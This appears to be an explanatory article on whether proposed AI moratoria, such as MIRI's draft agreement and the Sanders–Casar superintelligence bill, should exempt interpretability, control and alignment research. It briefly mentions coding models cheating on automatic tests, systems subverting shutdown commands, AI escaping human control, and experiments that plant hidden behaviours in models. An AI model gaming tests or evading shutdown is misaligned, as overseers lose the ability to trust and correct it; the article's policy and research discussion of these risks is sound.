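# Whether a Moratorium on AI Development Should Exempt Control and Interpretability Research

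## What a moratorium on AI development would stop, and what safety research is

A moratorium on AI development is a binding or agreed halt to a defined set of AI activities, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Most proposals target frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters mainly fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. A "pause" is usually shorter or voluntary, such as one company's decision to delay a training run.

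The idea of a moratorium reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. By September 2026 it had reached the US Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. Some people want slower progress without a moratorium. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to a later essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

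Safety research can look, from outside, just like the work a moratorium is meant to stop, because safety researchers also run large models, retrain them and publish what they learn. The question is whether these researchers should have an exemption, a provision that lets an activity continue although the moratorium's general terms would stop it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates safety progress (the ability to develop new AI capabilities safely) from risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A moratorium is a form of capability restraint, and a badly drafted one could damage the other two.

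### What exactly stops

In February 2026 the British peer Lord Hunt called for an international agreement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The headline has "research" but his text has "development", and he does not say whether scientists could keep studying superintelligence. That difference may determine whether a safety researcher's job is legal. A moratorium can stop large training runs, further training of existing models, the release or internal use of models, and research itself, and each of these restrictions would affect safety research differently.

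A frontier model starts with pre-training, a very large run in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training data well. Regulators can measure a run's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and cap it. Sanders and Casar's bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A halt to large runs would leave researchers with existing models to study but no new ones. Suppose a researcher has a method that detects when the answer from today's largest model conflicts with information the model holds internally. She cannot find out whether the method works on a much more capable model until somebody trains one.

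After pre-training, developers train models further to make them follow instructions or do a particular job well, which is usually called post-training or fine-tuning. Safety researchers do this constantly and on a small scale. For example, they might train a harmless hidden habit into a copy of a model, then see whether colleagues who haven't been told about it can find it. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original model cost. Under the bill's pause, as The Standard describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, that rule would stop this experiment on any model above the threshold, unless the bill makes an exception.

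Release matters most to researchers outside the companies. If the law forbids a company to release a finished model, a university group that relies on public access cannot examine it, while the company's own staff may still be able to run it. Limits on internal use would restrict the staff too. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei has urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days. He worries that AI could begin to improve itself and escape human control. A safety team that wants its newest model to write the code for an experiment on the successor would need to know whether such a rule allowed this.

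A ban on research itself reaches furthest, because it can apply even to someone with no chips. Its purpose is to slow algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If this progress continues, somebody will eventually be able to train cutting-edge systems on laptops, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* raises in its account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. A limit on large training runs would then stop very little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs limits on training with limits on research. Limits on research could catch a safety researcher who, while working out what each part of a model does, discovers that some parts do nothing useful. Her paper would make the model easier to understand,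 but it would also show every developer how to build one that needs less computation. This side effect is called capability leakage, the gain in AI capability that results from research permitted on safety grounds.

Drafters can combine these restrictions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a global halt that could cover pre-training, post-training and deployment together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that also produced the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A much narrower restriction is Anthropic's. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company said in November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and smaller-scale internal research continued in the meantime. Sanders and other lawmakers have proposed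 a moratorium on new data centers, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That would limit the supply of computing power without forbidding any particular use of it.

### The fields of safety research

Safety research is work that mainly makes AI systems better understood, better behaved or easier to keep within limits. Capability research is work that mainly enables them to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Both definitions depend on a project's effects, which nobody knows for certain before it is finished, so any exemption also needs a test for telling the two apart.

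Interpretability research is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict what it does. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour by hand. Training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights automatically, without explaining what they do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes identify and activate features inside a model that go with certain inputs or outputs, but they consider its deeper workings effectively opaque. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model discusses medicine, strengthen it artificially, and check whether the model then drifts towards medical subjects. If it does, she has some evidence that the pattern helps produce the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

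Control research is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if training has not given them the goals their developers intended. For example, a company that wants an AI system to write software might study whether limiting the system's access and checking its code would prevent serious harm even if the system were untrustworthy. Control could let people get useful work from a system before anyone has solved the harder problem of giving it the right goals. Scher and colleagues think control is unlikely to succeed with the first human-level systems, and doubt that anyone could be confident it had succeeded.

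Alignment research addresses that harder problem by trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For Barnett and Scher, this means understanding the systems well enough to shape their goals. For example, if a coding model learns to pass an automatic test without solving the underlying problem, an alignment researcher might change the training so that the model does solve it, then check whether the improvement carries over to tasks unlike those it trained on. Alignment is probably the hardest of the fields to reconcile with a moratorium, because the work often requires further training and a coding model that stops cheating on its tests is also a better product. Interpretability and control researchers can do more of their work on a frozen model, an existing model that people may run and study but not train to be more capable.

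Safety-relevant theory is mathematical and conceptual work on learning, agency or verification that bears on safety and needs little computing power. For example, a mathematician might try to prove under what assumptions a system that is uncertain about its own goal would let a human correct it. A limit on training runs would not affect her work, but a ban on research might, if officials decided that her theorem could also help someone train models more efficiently.

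### Why a drafter cannot avoid the question

An exit condition is a condition that must be met before a moratorium is lifted. The 2023 letter set only a minimum duration. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to work on shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, and governments to fund technical safety research.

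The Future of Life Institute's letter said research should be "refocused" on making existing state-of-the-art systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The letter asked for a halt only to training above the level of GPT-4, so work on existing models needed no exemption. But if drafters used the same wording for an exemption, it would cover a good deal of capability research, because a more accurate model can do more.

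Astral Codex Ten recounts that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause. One objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another was that the main benefit, extra time for alignment research, depends on when the pause happens, because alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on. This second objection led to the proposal for a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous. Its obvious weakness is that nobody may recognise that moment. But the case for a surgical pause treats safety research as the main reason to pause, so a pause that stopped this research would lose most of its purpose.

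The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no end date. The ban would stay in force until scientists had reached a wide consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to October 22, 2025, and lists the artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon among the signatories.

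To reach that consensus, scientists would need evidence that methods for understanding, steering and containing very capable systems work, and somebody has to produce that evidence while the prohibition is in force. The people who want the longest halts seem to accept this. Barnett and Scher would end their moratorium when the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They expect this might take decades of dedicated research, and they admit that they do not yet know what all the technical problems are. One possible condition in the later MIRI draft is an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, which the field could not build if its researchers had stopped work.

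This argument does not apply to Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, because the ban is permanent and no research is needed to lift it. Their pause on advanced AI would end once there was a working regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, which Congress could in principle create without any scientific breakthrough. But the regulator would have to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as Sanders and Casar's example of subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of any it found. Somebody would need to know how to find such a capability and how to tell whether it was really gone. Removing it would also mean modifying the model, which the pause reportedly forbids.

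If a moratorium's text does not mention research, its general terms determine which research can continue. If they cover only very large training runs, most interpretability work and nearly all theory can continue, and an exemption would add little. If they cover any modification of a large model, a good part of alignment research would have to stop. So even if the moratorium's exit condition depends on research, whether that research needs an exemption depends on what the general terms cover.

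### Three possible answers

A broad exemption would permit work with a safety purpose even where it involves training or methods that the moratorium otherwise forbids. This offers the best chance of meeting the moratorium's exit condition. However, it also gives every developer a reason to describe its projects as safety research, and even honest researchers can unintentionally advance AI capabilities.

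Another option is to exempt the research under limits. The law might allow work on frozen models only, or training below a fixed amount of computation, or projects that an official panel has approved. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that governments would start vetting safety research for its effect on capabilities, and that vetting would slow the research substantially, much as drug regulation slows medical research. She was writing about pauses in general, but her prediction applies most directly to exemptions that require approval.

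Alternatively, the drafter can exempt nothing by name. This need not be the harshest option, because the law would define what it forbids by size or effect, and anyone could do whatever fell outside that definition. Officials would never have to judge anyone's motives, but safety work inside the definition would stop too, however valuable it was.

The researcher who wants to train a hidden habit into a copy of a large existing model would fare differently under each rule. Under a broad exemption, she could begin as soon as the authorities accepted that her work is safety research. Under a limited one, she would have to keep her run below the ceiling or wait for the panel, and perhaps show that the altered copy is no more capable than the original. If the law had no exemption, her purpose would be irrelevant. She could proceed if the law counted only the computation in her own small run, but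 not if it banned modifying any model above a certain size.

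## What proposed agreements and bills would allow

One of the strictest proposals so far is an agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025, to be made between the United States, China and as many other countries as would join. It would halt the advance of AI until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A researcher could still train a hidden habit into a copy of a large model, because that would fall well within the agreement's training limits. But its research limits could stop another researcher from working on new training methods.

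### Training under the MIRI draft

The draft prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring from an international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, and anyone may carry out smaller runs without approval. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues set these limits cautiously because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Some existing models exceed the main ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would let people keep using both models but would prohibit training new ones at that scale.

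Almost anything a safety researcher does to a model's weights would count as a training run. The definition covers every computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But most safety experiments use very little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a hidden behaviour into a model with 100 billion weights, using ten million tokens of examples, would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that would require approval.

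The researcher might have more trouble finding somewhere to do this work. Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group could run plenty of experiments but could not secretly train a frontier model. Their combined memory is 1,280 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes in the common 16-bit format, so anyone studying it in that format would have to work in a monitored facility, even if she never changed a weight. The draft permits this, since inspectors would be there to distinguish running a model from training one, but an outside researcher would still need the facility owner's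 permission.

The rules are much stricter for researchers with new training methods. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the Coalition Technical Body, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. Suppose an alignment researcher finds a training method that stops small models from cheating on tests, and wants to try it in a run of 5 × 10²² operations. The run is well below the ceiling for new models, but she could not start until officials had added her method to the whitelist. Even if the method worked in that run, she could not test it on a new frontier model.

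This is still less restrictive than Barnett and Scher's global halt, which could ban all post-training and so prevent the hidden-habit experiment at any scale.

### Research under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train a model that has it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

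Article VIII of the draft restricts research according to its effect, regardless of motive. It covers work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, such as a way to train a large model across many small clusters that inspectors do not monitor. It divides restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work, and bars countries from funding, teaching or publishing anything in the prohibited category.

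The article expressly permits work on specific applications, and the main text gives self-driving cars as an example. The article does not name alignment or interpretability. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so neither field would necessarily have to stop. But safety researchers would have to consider how closely their work resembles work that improves frontier models. Elsewhere, the draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include a model's architecture, the choice and generation of its training data, and the algorithms that train it, both during and after pre-training. The definition leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting.

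If officials used this definition to decide what to restrict, most control research could continue. For example, having one model check another's code before anyone runs it doesn't change either model's weights. Most interpretability research could continue for the same reason, unless a discovery pointed directly to a better architecture. Alignment research would be the most likely to be restricted, because it often involves looking for better training algorithms or better sets of examples, which the definition explicitly lists. An official could still conclude that a particular method would make models more honest without making them more capable, but someone would have to make that case for each new method.

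The effect on safety-relevant theory is harder to predict. Scher and colleagues want the option to extend the restrictions beyond deep learning, the approach behind today's models, if another approach looks likely to lead to superintelligence. They worry that such an approach would need far less computing power, so limits on chips would not stop it. A mathematician who studies how an ideal agent would learn and plan has no training runs to inspect, but she might be closer to such an approach than an engineer who fine-tunes language models.

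Article IX deals with checking compliance. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research, so governments could rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Many of them work on safety and could expect interviews even if their own projects were legal, because inspectors looking for hidden capability research have to talk to the people capable of doing it.

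### How the MIRI draft could end

The draft's restrictions could make it harder to meet the conditions for lifting them. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an alignment field with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The first two conditions depend on alignment research, the field that the research limits are most likely to affect.

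Scher and colleagues do not expect AI systems to get around this by doing the alignment research themselves. Some companies hope AI systems will do so, and this is a common argument for a short pause. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if the companies were much more cautious than they are now. But they think early human-level systems may not be able to solve the hard problems quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Their agreement would stop progress before AI systems could automate AI research, so human researchers would have to do most of the work of meeting the exit condition.

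The draft leaves room for official permission to exceed the training limits. Under Article II, development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence if the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it. This implies that the body can authorise some larger runs, so an alignment team that needed one could presumably apply. The body also has a division for research controls and can propose changes to the boundaries of restricted research.

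But an application could fail for political reasons. The body answers to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and either country can veto the body's decisions. If an American company proposed a large alignment experiment, China might suspect the company of trying to build a better model, and could block the experiment without proof. The body's director-general can change the limits immediately when inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This power is more useful for tightening the rules than for helping a safety team, which could rarely argue that waiting a month endangered anyone.

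The tension is therefore smaller than it appears from Article VIII alone, because researchers could still use existing models and small training runs. It remains a serious problem for research that needs new training methods at scale, because the exit conditions don't require either government to allow it.

The draft also assumes that people can safely keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues say that if somebody had already trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Sanders and Casar think AI has reached roughly that point. They say in a press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, an agreement signed today might have to restrict access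 to the frozen models that interpretability and control researchers depend on.

### An exception for a single institution

In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil avoid the problem of sorting research projects by making an exception for a place. They propose a global limit on the computation used to train a model, and only one institution could go above it. This is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a secure body under international control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks.)

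Inspectors would find this rule fairly easy to apply, because any very large training run outside MAGIC would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Safety researchers inside MAGIC could also test their methods on new frontier models, which is very difficult under the MIRI draft. However, everyone outside would have to rely on MAGIC's staff to choose the right experiments and report the results honestly. Capability research would also continue, with the most advanced work concentrated in MAGIC, and everyone else would have to trust MAGIC to be careful with it. Scher and colleagues also envisage a globally monitored project, but they would create it after alignment research had succeeded, as a condition for lifting the restrictions.

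### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

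This threshold is ten times higher than the MIRI draft's, so the bill would cover fewer models. A researcher could fine-tune gpt-oss-120B without limit. Above the threshold, though, the bill is stricter about small experiments. Its reported ban on modifying covered systems would prohibit the hidden-habit experiment, which the MIRI draft would let her do without asking permission.

Sanders and Casar do not mention an exemption for safety research or testing in their one-page summary of the bill or in their press release. If the bill itself has none, a mistake about what the pause covers could bring severe penalties. An individual who violates or circumvents the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and an organisation could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A university lawyer who was unsure whether an interpretability experiment modified a covered model would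 probably advise against running it.

The permanent ban could also affect safety research, depending on what counts as superintelligence. The sponsors announced the bill on September 3, before introducing it, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their one-page summary from that time covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they were describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

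These words matter because the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the earlier wording, an official could plausibly argue that today's best models already qualify, and order the destruction of the models that safety researchers most need to study. Researchers also sometimes retrain a model to find out what dangerous things it could do. If a little extra training made the model match human performance, the earlier phrase about easy modification would have made that model illegal. The later wording makes both outcomes less likely. But a model that could disempower humanity would still count, even on an isolated computer in a safety laboratory, because isolation would not change its abilities.

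Casar also says in the press release that the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That could rule out using a covered model to do alignment research on its successor. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A safety team that wanted to study this ability would need permission to keep a model that has it.

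The lack of an exemption might matter less here than in the MIRI draft because the pause could be much shorter. If Congress set up the department quickly, a safety researcher might lose a year or two. She could then apply under the new rules, and the department's expert advisers could press for those rules to allow her work. But a new cabinet department could take a long time to staff, and the sponsors' summaries give no date by which the pause must end.

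Some safety researchers support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". The article also describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

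### The data-center moratorium bill

Sanders had introduced a different moratorium in March 2026. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop only the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, although Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as legislation for "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Anyone could continue to train, modify and study models with the chips already installed, so neither safety researchers nor companies trying to build superintelligence would need an exemption for this work.

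The bill does not mention research, and it has no exception for a data center that would serve only safety researchers. Its broad definition of an AI data center includes any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also includes any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. A university could not build a computer of that size for interpretability research. It might also be unable to upgrade the chips in one it already had, because the definition covers equipment such as server racks and the bill prohibits upgrades as well as new buildings.

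Researchers outside the United States could lose access to chips. The bill would prohibit the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The American laws must provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from job displacement, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. A country with an excellent AI safety institute could therefore still be denied chips because of its labour laws.

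None of these conditions requires a scientific breakthrough, although officials would need reliable tests before they could approve a product as safe. Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly in one of the new laws. The bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause but leave out its request that safety research continue.

An exemption for safety research would be hard to add to this bill without further changes. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering matters such as its water use, noise and wages, but the bill would not require them to cover what the chips are computing. The secretary could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections, but an inspector who saw a new building full of chips would not know whether its owner was using them for interpretability research or to train the next frontier model.

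The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it. Like the superintelligence bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would stop | Safety work it would allow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of existing models above 10²³; research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Study of existing models; training below 10²² without approval, if the research limits permit the method; larger runs below the ceilings, with approval and whitelisted methods; possibly runs above the ceilings, with explicit authorisation | Coalition Technical Body, subject to a veto by the United States or China |
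| *Taking Control* (2023) | Training above a global limit, except at MAGIC | Work on models below the limit; work on larger new models only inside MAGIC | The countries that control MAGIC |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superintelligence, permanently; work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, until the new department has set rules | Work on smaller models; the sponsors' summaries mention no exemption for larger ones | The new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
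| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | All research that can use existing computing power; no exception for new safety facilities | Congress ends the moratorium; the Secretary of Energy checks compliance |

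## How to tell safety research from capability research

If an exemption covers safety research, officials have to decide which projects qualify, usually before anyone knows the projects' effects. Officials applying Article VIII of the MIRI draft would have the same difficulty, because it restricts research by its effect. In practice, they could judge a project by the researcher's purpose, its subject, the activity involved (what the researcher trains or runs), or its measured effect on a model's capability.

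### Purpose

An official can judge what a researcher is trying to achieve from the application, the source of funding and the laboratory's past work. This test would avoid exempting a company that openly wants a cheaper chatbot. Purpose also affects later research, since people who want to understand models will probably choose different follow-up projects from people who want to improve them. In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda cares more about what a field admires than about whether any one paper is published. He would be sad if interpretability researchers gained status mainly by making models better.

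An honest safety researcher can still speed up AI development. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

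Nobody knows how much RLHF accelerated AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guesses that his work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, sped up progress by a few tenths of one percent and brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days. One commenter thought RLHF mattered far more, crediting it with most of ChatGPT's success and ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Someone replied that this would be only 2–5% of all AI investment, and estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

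The commenters also disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. Some thought it was mostly the free and convenient chat interface. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on good example answers and its successor with RLHF, but comparing the two may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because their other training data may also have differed. One commenter argued that a different team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

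These are all guesses, and none of the specific estimates of delay is longer than a few weeks. However, the reasons for thinking the effect was small depend partly on conditions that a moratorium would change. Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, so their accidental contributions are a small fraction of progress. If everyone else had to stop, those contributions could be most of the remaining progress, even if they were no larger than before. The argument that somebody else would have invented the method anyway would also be harder to make, because the law would forbid most other people from trying.

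An applicant can easily make a project seem to have a safety purpose by describing it differently, sometimes without lying. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes how people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, and how researchers emphasise safety to appeal to grantmakers. An exemption would strengthen the incentive to emphasise safety, because the description could decide whether a project was legal.

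It may also be unclear whose purpose counts. In the 2023 debate about publishing, some participants suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the company improve its models. Others thought the team was almost completely free to choose its research. An official would have even less information than they did.

### Subject

A regulator could instead publish a list of permitted subjects that includes interpretability, control and alignment but excludes research on faster training. Officials could apply the list quickly and would not have to judge anyone's sincerity. But projects on the same subject can have very different effects, and the standard example comes from interpretability.

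In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen. If a story introduces "Ana Petrov" and later mentions "Ana" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ana" and makes "Petrov" a more likely next word. The researchers argued that mechanisms like this account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

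Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to design a new architecture based on state space models, a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every token with the others, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model's computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but these models were worse at language.

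To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models a task based on induction heads. Each model read 30 symbols, including a special marker that appeared twice, and had to name the symbol that had followed the marker the first time. A model with attention, the transformer's mechanism for comparing tokens, scored 100%. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens, so they built an architecture called H3 to do both, and it scored 100%.

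H3 also predicted ordinary text better than one of the older state space models. Its perplexity, a common measure that is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 for the older model and 20.6 for a transformer of the same size. A version of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6.

*Interpretability externalities case study* (2023) presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. One person replied that no advance of this kind had contributed to state-of-the-art models. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, H3 was the first to close most of the gap with attention, but a year later designers replaced its fixed mechanism with one that adapts to the input. The finding about induction heads, which inspired H3, still helped advance a line of capability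 research.

Other estimates of how much interpretability research advances capabilities are higher. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that long study of attention mechanisms has led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. But he counts engineers' informal analyses as interpretability, and a regulator might not. The estimate depends a good deal on how broadly one defines the field.

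Interpretability research's effects on capabilities may grow, even if they have been small so far. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* suggests that better interpretability tools would help both alignment and capability research, in which case the field may have done little for capabilities only because it isn't very good yet. One commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. That is reassuring about those techniques, but less so about a deep discovery about how models work. If a moratorium can end only once interpretability succeeds, its drafters should expect the research to help capabilities most when it is going well.

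A list of exempt subjects also gives people a reason to apply the subjects' names too broadly. For example, scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, but Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term for methods that improve models' performance in mathematics.

### Activity

Under an activity test, the official looks at what the researcher trains or runs, regardless of what the project is for. The MIRI draft's training limits work like this. Inspectors can count chips and estimate computation, so a company could not get permission for a huge training run by calling it alignment research.

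The weakness of a compute threshold is that people can have important ideas without large experiments, and a theorist might not train any models. For their perplexity comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, each run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-hundredth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft.

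An activity test can also stop harmless work. For example, a ban on any change to a large model's weights would rule out the hidden-habit experiment. A limit on computation would avoid this, but a developer could then split a large training run into smaller ones. To prevent that, the law would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including what was used to train any earlier version it was built on.

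Developers can also make a system more capable without further training. They can give the model better tools, let it reason for longer before answering, or run many copies that check one another's work.

### Measured effect

Ren and colleagues tried to use measurement rather than argument to decide which research counts as safety research. To find out whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general capability, they first gave each model a single capability score.

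Suppose that several models take several capability tests. Ren and colleagues put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a test with widely spread scores would dominate the others. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j, and wⱼ is the multiplier that the analysis gives to test j, then

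capability scoreᵢ = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢₙwₙ

where n is the number of tests. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the 26 chat models in their main analysis, this one score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

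They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher result always meant a safer model, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are m models with no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / (m(m² − 1))

Suppose the most capable of four models is the second safest, the second most capable is the safest, and the other two have the same rank in both lists. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

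For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The safety benchmarks ranged from one extreme almost to the other:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
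|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
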